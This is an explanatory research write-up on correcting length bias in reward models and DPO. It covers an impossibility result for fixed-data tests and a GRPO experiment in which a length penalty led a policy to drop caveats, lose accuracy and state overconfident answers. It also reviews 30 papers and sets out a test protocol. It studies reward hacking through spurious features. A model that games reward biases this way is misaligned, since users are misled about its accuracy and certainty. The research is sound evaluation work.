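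Lamparth and colleagues showed that a length correction can remove most of the correlation between length and reward across prompts without reducing it within prompts. They tested a published calibration method that subtracts the estimated effect of length from a reward model's scores. When answers to different AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, the method reduced the average size of the correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy only ever chooses between answers to the same prompt. When the reward models scored 64 answers to each prompt, the average size of the correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the answers that one of the reward models selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A second method, from Fein and colleagues, reduced the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval for all five models.

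Held-out preference pairs are a similarly limited test of DPO. For example, BA-DPO had a near-zero accuracy gap on the smaller model, but its accuracy was barely above chance.

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing policies trained with and without it. They check for changes in true quality and in other spurious features, which are features that do not themselves make an answer better.

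| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the penalty is too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. It can also happen because length carried useful information, in which case even a weak penalty lowers quality. Whether a result counts as overcorrection may also depend on whose labels the researchers used to estimate the length bias, since people and language-model judges favour length to different degrees.

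### Why fixed data cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed data can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if researchers know the true quality of every answer. The proof uses answers with three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, while the learned reward is the sum of all three. The features are independent in the fixed data, and the correction completely removes length from the learned reward.

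The result depends on how the features correlate in the reference model's answers. The values in the table are for β = 1 and features with a standard deviation of 1.

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
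| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the reference model's longer answers tend to be worse, removing the reward for length improves quality. If they tend to be better, the same correction lowers it. Yet the fixed answers, the original reward and the corrected reward are identical in all four rows, so every test on them gives the same result. (The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall. The definition of substitution counts a change in either direction, so the label can cover cases where a second bias shrinks.)

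The theorem shows that fixed data can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also assumes that the fixed answers come from a different distribution than the reference model's. If the reference model generated them and β is known, researchers can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy would produce. The estimate is poor when training favours answers that the reference model rarely produces, which is common when β is small.

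Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the reward. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged, but it changes the optimal policy as if β had doubled. A correction that shrinks the reward could therefore shorten answers by keeping the policy closer to the reference model, without removing any bias toward length.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the changes in true quality and in the other spurious features, measured on the policies' own answers, are enough to identify the outcome. The result follows almost directly from the definitions. Measuring true quality and deciding which features to include are harder in practice.

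### A penalty that made a model overconfident

To look for substitution in actual training runs, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an explicit 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens from its score, set λ to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested each model on new prompts, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, and on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, where the model had to supply an answer and state its confidence.

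| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty hardly changed either measure, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

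Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as harmful substitution. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty gives the policy another reason to drop its caveats. The loss of accuracy is better supported than this explanation. At λ = 8, stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from more wrong answers. The researchers did not test whether confidence had more influence on the reward for the penalised policies' answers. If the rise in confidence was only a side effect of the damage, "overcorrection" would describe the result just as well.

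The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% at λ = 8. The experiment used one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

### What the theory covers in DPO

The experiment used reinforcement learning and a separate reward model, so it does not show that DPO with a length correction has the same effect. The theory extends only partly to DPO. The test based on the policies' own answers works for any DPO correction because it compares two trained policies, regardless of how they were trained.

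The proof of the impossibility result covers only corrections applied directly to a finished model's implicit reward, such as subtracting a penalty per token from its scores and then finding the best policy for the corrected scores. It applies to benchmarks whose results don't change when a constant is added to every score for a prompt, including those that only compare answers to the same prompt.

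R-DPO, SamPO and SimPO instead change the loss and train a new policy. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same limitation to apply to these methods but do not prove it. R-DPO is closest to the proven case. If R-DPO and standard DPO both reached their exact optimum, R-DPO's policy would be the best one for DPO's implicit reward minus a penalty of α per token. Real training may stop well short of that optimum, as the mismatch between R-DPO's predicted and measured answer lengths suggests. SimPO is further from the proven case because it has no reference model to define the implicit reward or limit its size.

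### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to certify success by their standard. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution, including those by Kim and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues. The remaining 13, including those on SimPO and SamPO, did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on policy quality.

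For R-DPO, one of the five, the length penalty lowered the win rate on the Reddit summaries from about 56% to about 45% at β = 0.05. Park and colleagues called the drop not statistically significant, whereas Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. With 256 answers per model, an 11-point drop is about 2.5 standard errors, which supports Lamparth and colleagues. But this was the worst of several comparisons, and each setting had only one training run. In a later test on Llama-2-70B, which Lamparth and colleagues also cite, R-DPO shortened answers while the length-controlled win rate stayed flat or fell.

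A lack of certification is much weaker evidence than a demonstrated failure, and the 12 papers with better policies may well describe real successes. The standard is also demanding. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing with at least two reference models, which they didn't do in their own training experiment, and they accept that a test can only rule out substitution among the features it measures. Still, none of the 30 papers measured how much confidence the trained policy's answers express, even though a length penalty is likely to affect it.

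### A test protocol

The steps below adapt the checklist from Lamparth and colleagues to DPO and combine it with the evaluation methods described above.

1. **Train matched policies.** Train with and without the correction on the same data, from the same reference model and at the same β. Use several random seeds, and repeat the comparison with a reference model from another family. Add an uncorrected policy with a higher β whose answers are about as short as the corrected policy's. If it does equally well, the correction may only have kept the policy closer to its starting point.

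2. **Choose the other features in advance.** Include stated confidence, sycophancy, refusals and formatting. Ferrara and colleagues' finding that a strong R-DPO penalty increased the use of Markdown is one reason to track formatting. For sycophancy, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter, so a preference for brevity could favour them.

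3. **Generate new answers.** Give all the policies the same unseen prompts, including some that need long answers, and set the token limit high enough that it rarely cuts an answer off. Report the spread of lengths as well as the average.

4. **Compare the policies directly.** Show the judge the corrected and uncorrected policies' answers side by side in random order. Use one prompt that mentions concision and one that does not, report win rates with and without length control, and have people rate a sample. About 1,070 comparisons give a margin of error of 3 points, while 256 give 6.

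5. **Check accuracy without a preference judge.** Use questions with known answers, and make sure that the model has to write some of the answers itself, since MMLU missed the damage in the GRPO experiment. Add prompts with explicit word limits to see whether the policy can still adjust its length when asked.

6. **Report every change with its uncertainty.** Count the correction as a success only if quality improved and the chosen features stayed within a margin set beforehand. A wide confidence interval around zero does not show that a feature stayed the same.

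7. **Vary the strength of the correction.** If quality fell, repeat the test with smaller penalties. If one of them beats the uncorrected policy, the original penalty was too strong. If none does, the preference for longer answers probably carried information that the policy needed.
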